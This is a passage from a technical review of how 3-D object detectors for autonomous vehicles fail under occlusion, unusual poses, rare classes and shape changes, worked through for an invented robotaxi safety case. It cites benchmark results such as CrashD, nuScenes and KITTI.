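Choosing the weights is the difficult part. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) marks an undetected object as critical once it is inside the safety distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving. *EPSM* (2025) adds the likely severity of a collision. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a model to estimate criticality for pedestrians and other unprotected people, whose movements are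 harder to predict. Such a model could give wrong estimates for people in unusual poses, so a safety case that relied on it would need evidence for the model too.

All these metrics improve on AP for selecting and training detectors. Unless the test counts whole encounters, however, a high weighted recall can still conceal a few vans that the detector misses from start to finish. For the invented robotaxi, the requirement could therefore read:

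- When an object in a rare configuration lies in the robotaxi's path and becomes visible at 40 m or more, perception provides a box before the distance falls to 23 m.
- The near face of the box is no farther away than the object's real surface.
- The probability of failing to do this is at most 10⁻³ per encounter, over the mix of encounters expected in the ODD.

The requirement on missed objects needs a separate limit on false braking, since a detector that reported an obstacle everywhere would otherwise pass. Demonstrating a miss rate of 10⁻³ by testing alone would take thousands of representative encounters, so the developer also needs to know what makes a detector miss the same object in frame after frame.

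## How occlusion makes detectors fail

Occlusion can make a detector miss the same object in frame after frame. If a lorry parked at the kerb hides most of a pedestrian, it will keep hiding much the same part of her until the robotaxi drives far enough to change the angle. The misses therefore cluster within one encounter, and this pattern uses up the miss budget fastest.

Another object may block the view, as the lorry does. Every solid object also hides its own far side. An object can also extend past the edge of what the sensor covers. A camera image stops at its border, and a LiDAR has a steepest downward beam, so it is blind close to its own base. For a sensor at height *h* whose steepest beam points down at angle θ, the blind zone has radius

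$$r = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}.$$

*MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.2 m for a roadside sensor mounted at 1.5 m and 5.4 m for the same sensor at 2.5 m. Occlusion can also be total, so that no laser point or pixel comes from the object.

Dirt or water on the sensor is a separate problem because it thins out the whole scene. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulated this by removing LiDAR data. Mean AP (the average over classes, here out of 100) fell only from 64.7 to 56.9 at 60% loss, but to 34.1 with heavier loss. A lorry, by contrast, can hide one pedestrian from the LiDAR completely and leave the rest of the scene intact, which barely changes an average over all objects.

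### Counting the points on a pedestrian

LiDAR beams leave the sensor at fixed angular steps. An object of width *w* and height *h* at distance *R*, with a share *o* of its surface hidden, returns about

$$N \approx \frac{w}{R\,\Delta_h} \times \frac{h}{R\,\Delta_v} \times (1 - o)$$

points, where the two steps Δ are in radians. Suppose the robotaxi's LiDAR has steps of 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall at 40 m covers 3.6 columns and 6.1 rows, or about 22 points. If a parked car hides 70% of her, about 6 are left.

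Moving her to 73 m would reduce the count by the same amount, but the points would be spread over her whole body. Behind the car, they all fall on her head and shoulders, in one or two rows of three or four, so the count varies between 3 and 8 depending on where the beams land. By 23 m, the shortest distance in which the robotaxi can stop, the count has risen to 66 if she is fully visible and 20 if she is partly hidden.

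The number of beams on a data sheet is a poor guide to this count. Cui and colleagues calculated that an 80-beam sensor, which concentrates its beams just below the horizon, puts 21 beams on a car at 40 m. With evenly spaced beams, it would put 7 on the car. A developer therefore needs to calculate the count from the actual beam angles and mounting height.

### What few points do to the box

Occlusion can cause errors in both position and size. Suppose a lorry hides 70% of a 4.5 m car seen from the side. A box fitted tightly to the visible 1.35 m would be centred 1.6 m from the car's true centre and have an overlap of 0.30 with the true box. A learned detector usually does better because it has learned how long cars tend to be, but its estimate of the hidden part is then based on typical cars and may not match this one.

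Cui and colleagues trained CenterPoint, a common LiDAR detector, separately for four sensors. For cars 20 to 40 m away, the mean position error was 0.11 m with the 128-beam sensor and 0.77 m with the 16-beam one. Recall fell from 90% to 17%. The 16-beam dataset also had less than a third as many frames, so sparse points may not explain the whole difference.

A detector can get a car's heading wrong even when its predicted box overlaps the true box enough to count as a match. In one simulated frame from *GeoPillars* (2026), a baseline detector matched all 24 cars at an overlap of 0.5, yet its mean heading error for cars beyond 20 m was 30.7 degrees. This single frame does not show how often the failure occurs. Over the whole test set, the baseline reversed the heading of fewer than 1% of cars.

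Occlusion also makes an object's class harder to judge. A few points in a narrow column could be a pedestrian or a post. *A Survey of Robust LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Zimmer, Erçelik et al., 2022) reports that PointPillars confuses pedestrians with poles and tree trunks.

The detector often does propose a box for a hidden person but scores it too low. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *GACE*, using the Waymo Open Dataset, in which about 30% of labelled pedestrians have fewer than 20 points. They calculated that perfectly sorting one detector's existing boxes into right and wrong would raise its AP by 10.7 for pedestrians and 4.0 for vehicles. Their method, which rescores each box using its size, its points and its neighbours, raised pedestrian AP by 6.0. It adds no boxes, so the whole gain comes from better ranking. Because it uses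 neighbours, it might lower the score of a person standing where people rarely stand.

Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of sparse points without any occlusion in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*. They trained nine detectors on 64-beam scans and tested them on the same kind of scans thinned to 32 and 16 beams. Between 32 and 16 beams, the detectors' average AP fell from 74 to 53 for cars and from 48 to 21 for pedestrians, which have fewer points to lose. Part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar scan pattern, because the detectors had trained only on dense scans.

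### Why cameras fail differently

A camera still records many pixels of a partly hidden pedestrian, but occlusion can remove the cues to her distance. One cue is the place where her feet meet the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a car bonnet hides her legs up to 0.6 m. A detector that took the lowest visible point for her feet would place her at

$$40 \times \frac{1.5}{1.5 - 0.6} \approx 67\ \text{m}$$

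instead of 40 m. Apparent height can mislead in the same direction, because a person whose legs are out of sight looks shorter and so farther away. Learned detectors combine several cues and rarely make the error in this pure form.

Camera-based detectors can also merge objects. Two pedestrians, one behind the other, form a single region in the image, and the detector may output one box for both or remove the second box as a duplicate. LiDAR can separate them by distance if enough beams reach the one behind.

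Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, measured how much accuracy a detector loses when it lacks measured distances. Their system uses SAM3, an image model that outlines every object matching a word such as "pedestrian", and turns the outlines into 3-D boxes without training on 3-D labels. On nuScenes, a public set of drives in Boston and Singapore, it reached a mean AP of 18.3 with distances estimated from images and 29.8 with LiDAR distances inside the same outlines. The whole difference therefore came from where the boxes were placed.

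Poor box placement can hide the effect of occlusion. *BOP-Refer* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on drawing boxes around objects in single images. Their scores for 2-D boxes were 14 to 21 points higher for mostly visible objects than for partly hidden ones. Their scores for 3-D boxes hardly changed with visibility, because these boxes were poor even for objects in plain view. If a detector's accuracy barely changes with occlusion, a reviewer should therefore check how accurate it is on unoccluded objects.

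### How datasets grade occlusion, and what they leave out

The three best-known driving datasets measure different things.

| Dataset | What it grades | Grades | Left out of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Annotator's judgement of the front camera image | Fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded, unknown | Objects of unknown visibility, very small ones, and those more than half outside the image |
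| nuScenes | Share of the object visible across six cameras | 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–100% | Objects with no LiDAR or radar return |
| Waymo | LiDAR points in the box, with annotators marking hard cases | Level 1: more than five points; Level 2: one to five points, or marked hard | Objects with no LiDAR points |

The pedestrian with 6 points at 40 m is largely occluded on KITTI's scale and falls in the lowest nuScenes visibility band. On Waymo she belongs to Level 1, along with pedestrians in full view a few metres away, unless an annotator marks her as hard. A claim such as "tested on occluded pedestrians" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is given. LiDAR detector results broken down by nuScenes band need careful interpretation, because the bands describe what the cameras can see.

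The last column biases the scores upwards. Deniz and Koçyiğit counted 134,565 nuScenes objects within the scoring range, but the official evaluation uses only 121,861. The other 9% returned nothing to the LiDAR or radar, so missing them does not lower a detector's score. Some of them may be road users about to step or drive into view.

Researchers often filter their data further. Cui and colleagues dropped every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, because they could not place a stable box on so few. That rule would exclude the robotaxi's pedestrian at 40 m, even when fully visible. *Open-Vocabulary BEV Segmentation with 3D-Aware Geometric Constraints* (2026) scores only objects that are at least 40% visible, to match earlier work. Scoring Deniz and Koçyiğit's system with the same filter would remove 19% of the objects and raise the share found from 77% to 83%, with no change to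 the system.

Missing labels also affect training. If annotators leave a pedestrian with three LiDAR points unlabelled, the network learns to treat those points as background and give similar patterns low scores. A test set with similar missing labels will not reveal the problem. One solution is to label from a second viewpoint. Cui and colleagues filmed their track from a drone, which showed where the car was even when the LiDAR had no points on it.

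### Detection measured against occlusion

The most detailed recent figures come from Deniz and Koçyiğit, who sorted nuScenes objects by visibility and distance. They counted an object as found if their camera-and-LiDAR system placed a box within 4 m of it.

| Share of object visible | Under 15 m | 15–30 m | Over 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 80% | 59% | 33% |
| 40–60% | 92% | 79% | 54% |
| 60–80% | 96% | 85% | 60% |
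| 80–100% | 96% | 87% | 68% |

Deniz and Koçyiğit describe occlusion and distance as independent causes of loss, but the table suggests that they compound. At close range, the system found 17% fewer of the mostly hidden objects than of those in nearly full view, and beyond 30 m it found 51% fewer. This is expected from the point count, since a nearby object can lose most of its points and still have plenty.

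These percentages may not apply to a trained 3-D detector. The 4 m tolerance is almost the length of a car, so far fewer boxes might satisfy the robotaxi's requirement on the near face. The figures are for single frames, so they do not show whether the system missed the same objects throughout an approach.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a trained camera detector and a trained LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. An object counted as found if the detector's box overlapped the true box by more than 0.3, seen from above. Distance and LiDAR point count together affected detection more than the sum of their separate effects. Both detectors missed the object about nine times in ten when it was more than 50 m away and had fewer than five points.

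These results also suggest that a second sensor is not a fully independent safeguard. The LiDAR detector missed 39.8% of objects and the camera detector 53.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21% of objects together, but they missed 31%. Distance explains some of the gap, because far objects are hard for both, but even within 10 m the detectors jointly missed 5.2%, where independence would give 2.9%. At that range the number of LiDAR points was the best predictor of the outcome, and a nearby object with few points is usually small or partly hidden. Both sensors are mounted on the same vehicle, so a lorry that blocks one will often block the other. A safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would understate the rate of joint misses by a third overall, and by nearly half within 10 m.

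Track tests allow more control. Cui and colleagues drove a car at 10 km/h behind a parked one and compared the number of points *N* with the number from an unobstructed run at the same position:

$$\text{occlusion ratio} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{obstructed}}}{N_{\text{clear}}}.$$

In the partly occluded frames, the median loss was 78% for the 128-beam sensor and 90% for the 32-beam one. Even the densest sensors sometimes had fewer than ten points on the car. In the detection tests, after the 40-point filter had removed the worst frames, the 128-beam sensor's detector found 90% of cars within 20 m and every SUV. Occlusion probably accounts for much of that gap, because almost half of the car frames came from the runs behind the obstacle and none of the SUV frames did.

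### Remedies and the errors they add

Shape completion estimates the hidden part of an object from the visible part. *AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to label training data. The method generates a full 3-D model from the image that shows the most of the object, then matches that image to views of the model. It uses the matches to find the size, position and heading at which the model best fits the LiDAR points, and draws the box around the fitted model. It pools points from many frames when the object is stationary, but when the object is moving, it estimates the size once and keeps that estimate.

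A detector trained on these labels reached a mean AP of 42.8 on nuScenes, compared with 28.7 for the best comparable automatic labels. AP rose considerably for vehicles, whose far ends are often out of sight, but for pedestrians it was only 46.7, compared with 62.7 for an older method. About 79% of labelled nuScenes pedestrians have 15 points or fewer, which is too few for a reliable fit. When Lee and colleagues went back to fitting boxes tightly around the visible points for these pedestrians, pedestrian AP rose to 62.0.

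Deliberately stretching the generated models unevenly by 30% left the share of objects found almost unchanged but raised the size error by a fifth. The matching step compares appearance, so it cannot reject a model that looks right but has the wrong dimensions. For the robotaxi, a completed van that is too short could put the near face of the box behind the van's real near face, and the planner could not detect the error from the score. The method is also far too slow for use on the road. Four data-centre processors needed about 50 hours to label less than four hours of driving. A faster version on the vehicle would have no later frames to draw on.

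Temporal memory carries information from earlier sweeps into the current one. If each sweep puts 6 points on a stationary pedestrian, five sweeps give 30, but most fall on the same head and shoulders. If she walks at 1.5 m/s, she moves 0.6 m during those sweeps, more than her width, and the combined points smear unless the software corrects for her motion. Lee and colleagues found that treating 40% of moving objects as stationary lowered the mean AP of their labels by 3.5, while treating stationary objects as moving lowered it by 1.0.

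Memory is most useful for an object that was visible earlier but is now hidden. But it becomes outdated, since a pedestrian could be 3 m away in any direction two seconds after she disappears. Deniz and Koçyiğit found that their tracks sometimes jumped from one object to another and passed on a false speed. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus after predicting the bus's motion from its front section, which was no longer in view.

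Fusion combines sensors that miss different objects. In Cao and colleagues' data, 13.7% of pedestrians were found only by the camera detector, and another 20.8% only by the LiDAR detector. In one scene from *FOMO-3D* (2026), adding images recovered an adult and a construction worker whom a LiDAR-only model had missed. In another scene, the same system detected several nonexistent workers beside a real one, because their boxes all drew on the same patch of the image. Fusion may also work worst under severe occlusion, when it is needed most. *CAMF-Det* (2026), which tested detectors on drones, found that basic fusion could not use images consistently in those conditions.

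Some fusion rules improve average performance but worsen the detection of hidden objects. Deniz and Koçyiğit multiplied the score of each LiDAR box by 0.6 if no camera outline confirmed it, which raised CenterPoint's mean AP from 59.6 to 63.0. Most unconfirmed boxes are presumably false. But if the LiDAR has points on a pedestrian whom the cameras cannot make out, the rule might lower her box's score from 0.4 to 0.24, below a cut-off of 0.3, and cause a miss. A developer should therefore test such rules separately on partly hidden objects.

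Views from other vehicles or from roadside sensors can show what is behind the lorry. When Cui and colleagues raised a roadside LiDAR from 1.5 m to 2.5 m, the unseen strip of road behind a car shrank from 10.0 m to 4.6 m, although the blind zone at the sensor's base grew. Sharing data introduces timing and alignment errors. If a message about a car moving at 50 km/h arrives 0.1 seconds late, the car has moved 1.4 m. If the sender's heading is wrong by one degree, an object 40 m from the sender appears 0.7 m to one side of its true position. The robotaxi also cannot rely on another vehicle being in the right place.

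### Partly hidden and fully hidden objects

All these remedies need some measurement of the object, from this sensor or another, now or earlier. Without one, a better detector cannot help. Suppose two streets are identical except that a child stands behind the lorry in one of them. If no sensor has ever received anything from the child, the data are the same for both streets, so any detector must give the same output for both. It must either miss the child in one street or report a child who isn't there in the other. On Cui and colleagues' track, the car came back into view at about 8.9 m for all four sensors, which ranged from 16 to 128 beams, because the position of the parked car set the limit.

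Claims to the contrary usually rest on a looser meaning of the word. *MamBEV* (2025) presents a camera-based detector and shows example images in which the detector finds "fully occluded" vehicles. If a vehicle is invisible in every current image, the detector can place its box only by using earlier images or by guessing from the surroundings, such as a typical row of parked cars. Such guesses may be useful, but their hit rate on ordinary streets is weak evidence that the detector would find an overturned van.

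The safety case should therefore make separate claims for partly hidden and fully hidden objects. For partly hidden objects, the developer can set a detection requirement and test it at different distances and with different fractions of the object visible. For fully hidden ones, the developer has to argue from how the robotaxi drives, for example that it passes parked lorries slowly enough to stop for someone who steps out.

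The robotaxi's requirement, which applies to objects that become visible at 40 m or more, also needs a definition of "visible". If it means "has enough points for the detector", the requirement excludes every miss caused by too few points, and the detector passes those cases by definition. A geometric definition avoids this. For example, an object could count as visible when unobstructed straight lines run from the sensor to at least 30% of its facing surface. The pedestrian with 6 points then counts as visible, and the developer has to show that the robotaxi detects her in time or drives slowly enough to cope with a late detection.

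## How unusual poses and unfamiliar shapes make detectors fail

A detector can also miss an object that its sensor measures well. Suppose the overturned van in the invented robotaxi example is 5 m long, 2 m wide and 2.5 m high, and lies on its side across the lane with nothing blocking the robotaxi's view. At 40 m, the LiDAR would put about 250 points on the van, more than ten times as many as on a fully visible pedestrian. If the detector still outputs no box, the problem is how the points are arranged. The van's pose and shape stay the same as the robotaxi approaches, so the detector will probably keep missing it from frame to frame.

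### Assumptions built into the detector

Most detectors output boxes that turn only about the vertical axis. Take again the car with its nose raised 30 degrees, whose smallest upright box is 4.65 m long and 3.55 m high. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the box has a volume of 29.7 m³ and the car itself only 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 12.2 m³. The box's overlap with the car's true, tilted box is 12.2/29.7, or 0.41. A smaller upright box would contain less air but cut off parts of the car, and the best compromise reaches only about 0.54. No upright box can therefore meet KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for this car. For a car of length *l* and height *h* pitched by an angle φ, the enclosing box is *l* cos φ + *h* sin φ long and *l* sin φ + *h* cos φ high, which gives an overlap of

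$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{l^2 + h^2}{2lh}\,\sin 2\varphi},$$

which for this car falls below 0.7 at a pitch of only 7.5 degrees.

This limit doesn't show up in benchmarks because annotators draw their labels in the same format. If the label is the 29.7 m³ box, an upright box of ordinary car size inside it has an overlap of 0.41 and counts as a miss. The large box would be adequate for braking, since it is only 15 cm longer than the car, but a network trained on cars that stand on the road was never trained to output a car 3.55 m high.

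Many detectors make such an output even less likely because they start from a size template for each class and learn corrections to it. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) describes such templates as the usual design at the time. The height correction is typically the logarithm of the ratio of the real height to the template height. With a 1.5 m template, cars between 1.3 and 2.0 m high need corrections between −0.14 and 0.29, whereas the pitched car needs 0.86. CenterPoint has no templates and predicts sizes directly, but it learns to do so from the same upright cars.

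The van on its side does fit an upright box, but if the detector gives that box the proportions of a standing van, the overlap is at most 0.67, again just under 0.7.

Training also includes augmentation, which alters recorded scans to add variety. Developers typically rotate each scene about the vertical axis, mirror it, rescale it slightly and paste in labelled objects from other scenes. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) reports that PointPillars, trained on KITTI, reached an AP for cars of 62 out of 100 with no augmentation, 74 with the standard steps and 77 with pasted objects as well. But none of these steps puts a vehicle on its side. Rotating a scene about the vertical axis leaves the wheels on the road, and a pasted car keeps the pose the LiDAR recorded.

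Tilting the recorded cars would not fully solve the problem, because a scan contains points only on the surfaces that faced the sensor. If a developer rolls those points over by 90 degrees, the underside may now face the LiDAR, but it has no points. The network would then train on overturned cars without the axles and exhaust pipe that a LiDAR could detect on real ones.

### CrashD: ordinary, rare and damaged cars

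Lehner and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, CrashD, to measure how detectors respond to unfamiliar car shapes. They crashed cars into one another in a driving simulator with realistic physics, then scanned the damaged cars with a simulated 64-beam LiDAR resembling KITTI's. The cars stood 10 to 40 m away in an empty car park, unobstructed and with the damage facing the sensor. The researchers then repaired every car and scanned it again in the same place, so only the damage differed between the two scans.

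CrashD has 46,936 cars, half of them damaged, in 15,340 scenes. Twelve "normal" models resemble most cars on German and American roads. Seven "rare" models are older cars from several regions and a wedge-shaped sports car. The damage comes from frontal, rear or side impacts at three levels of severity.

The researchers tested three detectors trained only on KITTI: PointPillars; SECOND, which divides the scene into small 3-D cells; and Part-A², which also predicts where each point lies within its object. They then retrained each detector with their own augmentation method, 3D-VField, and tested it again. The table shows AP at an overlap of 0.7 before and after retraining.

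| | Normal, undamaged | Normal, crashed | Rare, undamaged | Rare, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.2 → 68.0 | 43.7 → 52.9 | 34.1 → 43.4 | 22.5 → 30.4 |
| SECOND | 72.7 → 76.5 | 56.7 → 60.5 | 41.9 → 47.5 | 32.8 → 36.1 |
| Part-A² | 83.1 → 88.8 | 63.3 → 73.8 | 74.0 → 81.1 | 52.3 → 61.3 |

Before the new augmentation, damage alone lowered the detectors' scores on normal cars by 16 to 22 points. Unusual car models lowered the scores of PointPillars and SECOND more than crash damage did, probably because a dent changes one area while an unusual design changes the whole outline. Part-A² performed much better on rare models, but severe side impacts on rare cars reduced its score from 75.1 to 32.2.

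On KITTI itself, the three detectors scored between 77 and 79 on cars of moderate difficulty. A developer who saw only those scores would have no reason to expect a 30-point gap between PointPillars and Part-A² on damaged rare cars.

### Most of the losses are badly fitting boxes

Lehner and colleagues also counted PointPillars' missed cars at three overlap thresholds. As shares of each group, the counts are:

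| Cars missed by PointPillars | Overlap of 0.1 | Overlap of 0.5 | Overlap of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, undamaged | 0.9% | 1.0% | 26% |
| Normal, crashed | 1.5% | 2.3% | 42% |
| Rare, undamaged | 0.4% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Rare, crashed | 0.7% | 2.1% | 60% |

The detector put a box on more than 99% of the rare crashed cars, but most of the boxes did not fit well enough to count. A planner can brake for a loose box, so the results are less alarming than they look from the AP alone, but how much less depends on where the error lies. At a threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size can be 1.5 m too far away and still pass. If the robotaxi planned to stop exactly at the near face of that box, it would hit the car at 4.2 m/s. At a threshold of 0.1, the error can be 3.7 m.

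The low miss rates also depend on accepting many false boxes. In the scans with rare crashed cars, 29% of PointPillars' boxes matched no car even at an overlap of 0.1, or roughly one false box per scene in a car park with nothing else in it. A developer would have to raise the confidence cut-off to make such a detector usable for driving, and it would then miss more real cars.

A miss rate of 0.7% is seven times the hypothetical robotaxi's limit of one miss per thousand encounters with objects in rare configurations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CrashD counts cars in single frames rather than whole encounters. But a dented car looks much the same in every frame of an approach, so a detector that misses it in one frame may miss it in the others too. CrashD is also an easy test in other respects, with no occlusion and nothing nearby that resembles a car. Its categories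 cover damage and unusual models but not tilt, so the results are little evidence of how well a detector would find a van on its side.

### What deforming the training cars recovered

3D-VField changes the shapes of the training cars. It moves LiDAR points up to 30 cm toward or away from the sensor along the laser's line of sight, and moves neighbouring points together so that surfaces stay smooth. The number of points doesn't change, and the pattern still looks like one a LiDAR could have recorded. The method learns deformations that make PointPillars fail, then applies one of them to a single car per scene during training.

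When Lehner and colleagues deformed every car in each scene, PointPillars' KITTI score fell from 77 to 59, because the training scenes no longer contained any ordinary cars. Deformations larger than 30 cm also lowered the score a little. With the fewer, smaller deformations they chose, KITTI scores hardly changed, and the deformations learned on PointPillars also helped the other two detectors.

The augmentation recovered only part of the performance lost on CrashD. On rare crashed cars, it recovered 18% of PointPillars' loss relative to undamaged normal cars, 8% of SECOND's and 29% of Part-A²'s. It had a larger effect on false boxes, which for PointPillars fell from 4,742 to 590 in this group, while the number of cars with no box at all fell from 87 to 7. The augmentation also helped KITTI-trained detectors on real recordings from Waymo's American data, raising PointPillars' score from 41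 to 45 and Part-A²'s from 50 to 56.

Much of the remaining loss seems to come from size. The researchers tried an earlier method that resizes the training cars to match the average dimensions of the test cars. This raised PointPillars from 22.5 to 48.2 on rare crashed cars, and to 76.4 when combined with 3D-VField. The detector had evidently learned how large cars are in KITTI's German recordings and drew its boxes accordingly. Resizing works well when a detector moves to another country, because developers can look up the dimensions of local cars, but they have no average dimensions for a configuration that has not appeared yet.

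### Detectors that tolerate rotation

Some detectors fail on ordinary cars when the heading is unfamiliar. *RIDE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) rotated KITTI scans about the vertical axis, first by up to 45 degrees either way, the usual range, and then by any angle. The AP for cars fell from 80 with the first rotations to 58 with the second for 3DSSD, and from 80 to 62 for IA-SSD. The rotations turned whole scenes, so part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar position of the surroundings.

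A car's class and size should stay the same when it turns, a property called invariance. Its position and heading should turn with it, which is called equivariance. For a detector *D*, a point cloud *P* and a rotation *T*, equivariance means that

$$D(T(P)) = T(D(P)).$$

Ordinary training teaches this only approximately, by showing the network many headings. Three methods build it into the network instead.

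*Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) presents TED, a detector that makes six copies of each scan, using three rotations with and without mirroring, and processes them all with the same network weights. It then aligns the resulting features and keeps the strongest response at each location. TED proposes boxes from this merged map and refines them with features from all six copies. An ordinary detector can also process several copies and merge its final boxes, but Wu and colleagues found that this took three times as long as TED and improved detection less.

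*Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Wu and Yi, 2022) introduces EON, a network that handles each object's rotation separately. This suits traffic, because a car can turn while the street around it stays still. EON computes features for four possible headings and predicts which one fits the object. It then describes the object's shape relative to its own front, adds information about the surroundings without their orientation, and rotates the box back to the object's actual heading. In indoor scans, EON found chairs that a standard detector had missed because they faced a wall.

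RIDE replaces some of the coordinates with distances and angles between neighbouring points, which stay the same when an object turns about the vertical axis. These measurements lose information, so RIDE also keeps the ordinary features, which it uses to predict the heading. The table shows each method's effect on KITTI objects of moderate difficulty.

| Method | Change in AP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
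| TED | Cars: 85.3 → 87.9 | Speed falls from 25 to 11 frames a second, and memory use about doubles |
| EON with PointRCNN | Cars: 78.3 → 78.6; pedestrians: 55.9 → 61.1 | About 2.5 frames a second |
| RIDE with IA-SSD, any heading | Cars: 62.2 → 68.2; pedestrians: 44.2 → 47.9 | Speed falls from 70 to 63 frames a second; pedestrians at usual headings: 52.4 → 48.0 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that pedestrians gain more than cars because they face in more directions, while most cars line up with the road. If so, an average over ordinary traffic will understate the benefit for a car that has spun across a lane. But at 2.5 frames a second, the robotaxi would have only three frames instead of 12 in which to find the van.

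Wang and colleagues report that RIDE makes IA-SSD 53% more robust to rotation. They measure robustness by the difference between the detector's scores at usual and arbitrary headings, which also shrinks when the detector gets worse at usual headings. For pedestrians, the difference fell from 8.2 points to 0.1, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score at usual headings. A safety case should therefore cite both scores, not just the difference.

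All three methods handle rotation about the vertical axis only. RIDE relies on this restriction, because its features are designed to stay constant by measuring distances on the ground plane and treating the height of each point as fixed. If one point on an upright van is 1.5 m directly above another, the horizontal distance between them is zero. When the van lies on its side, that distance becomes 1.5 m and both heights change, which changes the features.

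Yu and colleagues call an extension to all three axes straightforward, but it would take a lot of computation. In steps of 90 degrees, an object has four headings but 24 orientations in space. The detector would also lose useful information, since an object's orientation relative to gravity helps to identify it. A tall, thin cluster of points is probably a post or a person, while the same cluster lying flat may be a kerb or a fallen branch. According to *All You Need for Object Detection*, a 2025 survey, TSSTDet addresses orientation and occlusion together, and it too begins by running one shared network over rotated and reflected copies of the scan.

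### Rare classes

A van on its side is a rare example of a common class. Other classes are themselves rare, such as pushchairs and construction workers. Researchers call this distribution long-tailed, because a few classes supply most of the examples and many others have few each. In nuScenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. The standard benchmark ignores some rare classes and merges others into larger groups. For instance, it counts children as pedestrians, and most pedestrians in the data are adults, so a detector could do badly on children without much effect on its score.

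Peri and colleagues separated the classes again and trained detectors on all 18. The AP of CenterPoint was:

| CenterPoint | Over 50,000 labels | 5,000–50,000 labels | Under 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all classes | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| With class hierarchy | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 |
| With hierarchy and image filter | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 |

The hierarchy trains the network to label a pushchair as a pushchair, as a member of a broader group and as an object, so that rare classes can share features with common ones. The image filter keeps a LiDAR detector's box only if a separate camera-based detector has found something nearby. The LiDAR detector places boxes well but confuses small classes, while the camera detector recognises classes well but places boxes poorly. With the filter, AP rose from 8.7 to 31.6 for pushchairs and from 25.3 to 35.8 for construction workers.

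These large gains in AP come entirely from removing false boxes. The filter cannot add boxes, so it finds no more pushchairs and helps meet the robotaxi's requirement on missed objects only indirectly. With fewer false boxes, the developer can lower the confidence cut-off and detect more real pushchairs without braking more often for false detections. A safety case that cites the higher AP would have to show that the developer did lower the cut-off.

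AP for children was only 5.3 even with the filter. A child in an "adult" box counts as missed, so this score doesn't mean that the detector failed to see 95% of children. Peri and colleagues introduced a second measure that penalizes fewer confusions between related classes, and it raised the score for children to 16.9. Under their definition, a "child" box on an adult is no longer penalized, but a child with only an "adult" box still counts as missed. To learn whether the robotaxi would brake, a tester should count how many children have any usable box, whatever its label. The class still matters after detection, since a child may move less predictably than an adult.

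### Open-vocabulary and foundation-model detectors

Long-tailed training still needs labelled examples of every class. More recent work uses foundation models, which are networks trained on very large, general datasets, usually of images and text. An open-vocabulary detector uses such a model to look for whatever a person names in words. The developer could add "overturned van" to its list of target objects without first collecting thousands of labelled scans.

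The system by Deniz and Koçyiğit, which works this way, has half the mean AP of a trained CenterPoint, so it would be a poor replacement for the main detector. But its mistakes may differ, because it learned what vehicles look like from a much wider range of pictures. This makes it worth testing on overturned vans. Its mean AP does not show whether it can find them, because the score is an average over the ordinary nuScenes classes and does not isolate unusual poses.

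Foundation models have also changed how detectors use camera images. Peri's 2022 method used images only to reject LiDAR boxes. *FOMO-3D*, from 2026, uses image-based foundation models to propose objects as well. Proposing objects can reduce the number of missed objects, which rejecting boxes cannot do, but it can also create false detections. Both effects appeared in the system's scenes with construction workers.

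Models have improved faster at recognizing objects than at locating them in 3-D. A general-purpose model may correctly describe a photograph of an overturned van but fail to locate its near face, as the poor 3-D boxes in *BOP-Refer* suggest. LiDAR distances help, but they cover only the visible surface, so the system still has to estimate how far the object extends behind it. If it bases that estimate on the usual dimensions of an upright van, it is in effect still using the old size template.

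Someone also has to choose the words, and a list that contains "van" and "overturned van" may not cover a boat that has fallen off its trailer. Broad words such as "vehicle" or "obstacle" cover more objects but describe them less precisely. Detectors that look for any obstacle without naming it are a separate design measure.

### Small changes of shape with large effects

Security researchers have shown how sensitive detectors are to shape by searching for shapes that cause failures. Their results are useful evidence about the detector for a safety case, even if nobody intends to attack the vehicle.

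*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) compares two older detectors with two newer ones. On unaltered nuScenes scans, mean AP ranged from 35.9 for PointPillars to 70.5 for the newer FocalFormer3D. After one kind of small, targeted alteration to the scans, PointPillars lost 10% of its AP for cars, FocalFormer3D lost 39% and CenterPoint lost 66%. On Waymo data, FocalFormer3D and CenterPoint each lost about 90%. After another kind of alteration, PointPillars lost 85% on nuScenes and CenterPoint lost 4%.

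Detectors with better benchmark scores did not tolerate altered shapes better, and no detector tolerated every alteration. Nearby objects, which have the most points, were often as vulnerable as distant ones. The alterations particularly disturbed the estimated heading, even when the detector still found the object. A wrong heading can make a planner predict the wrong path for the object. In 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit a towed pickup truck because they predicted its path incorrectly.

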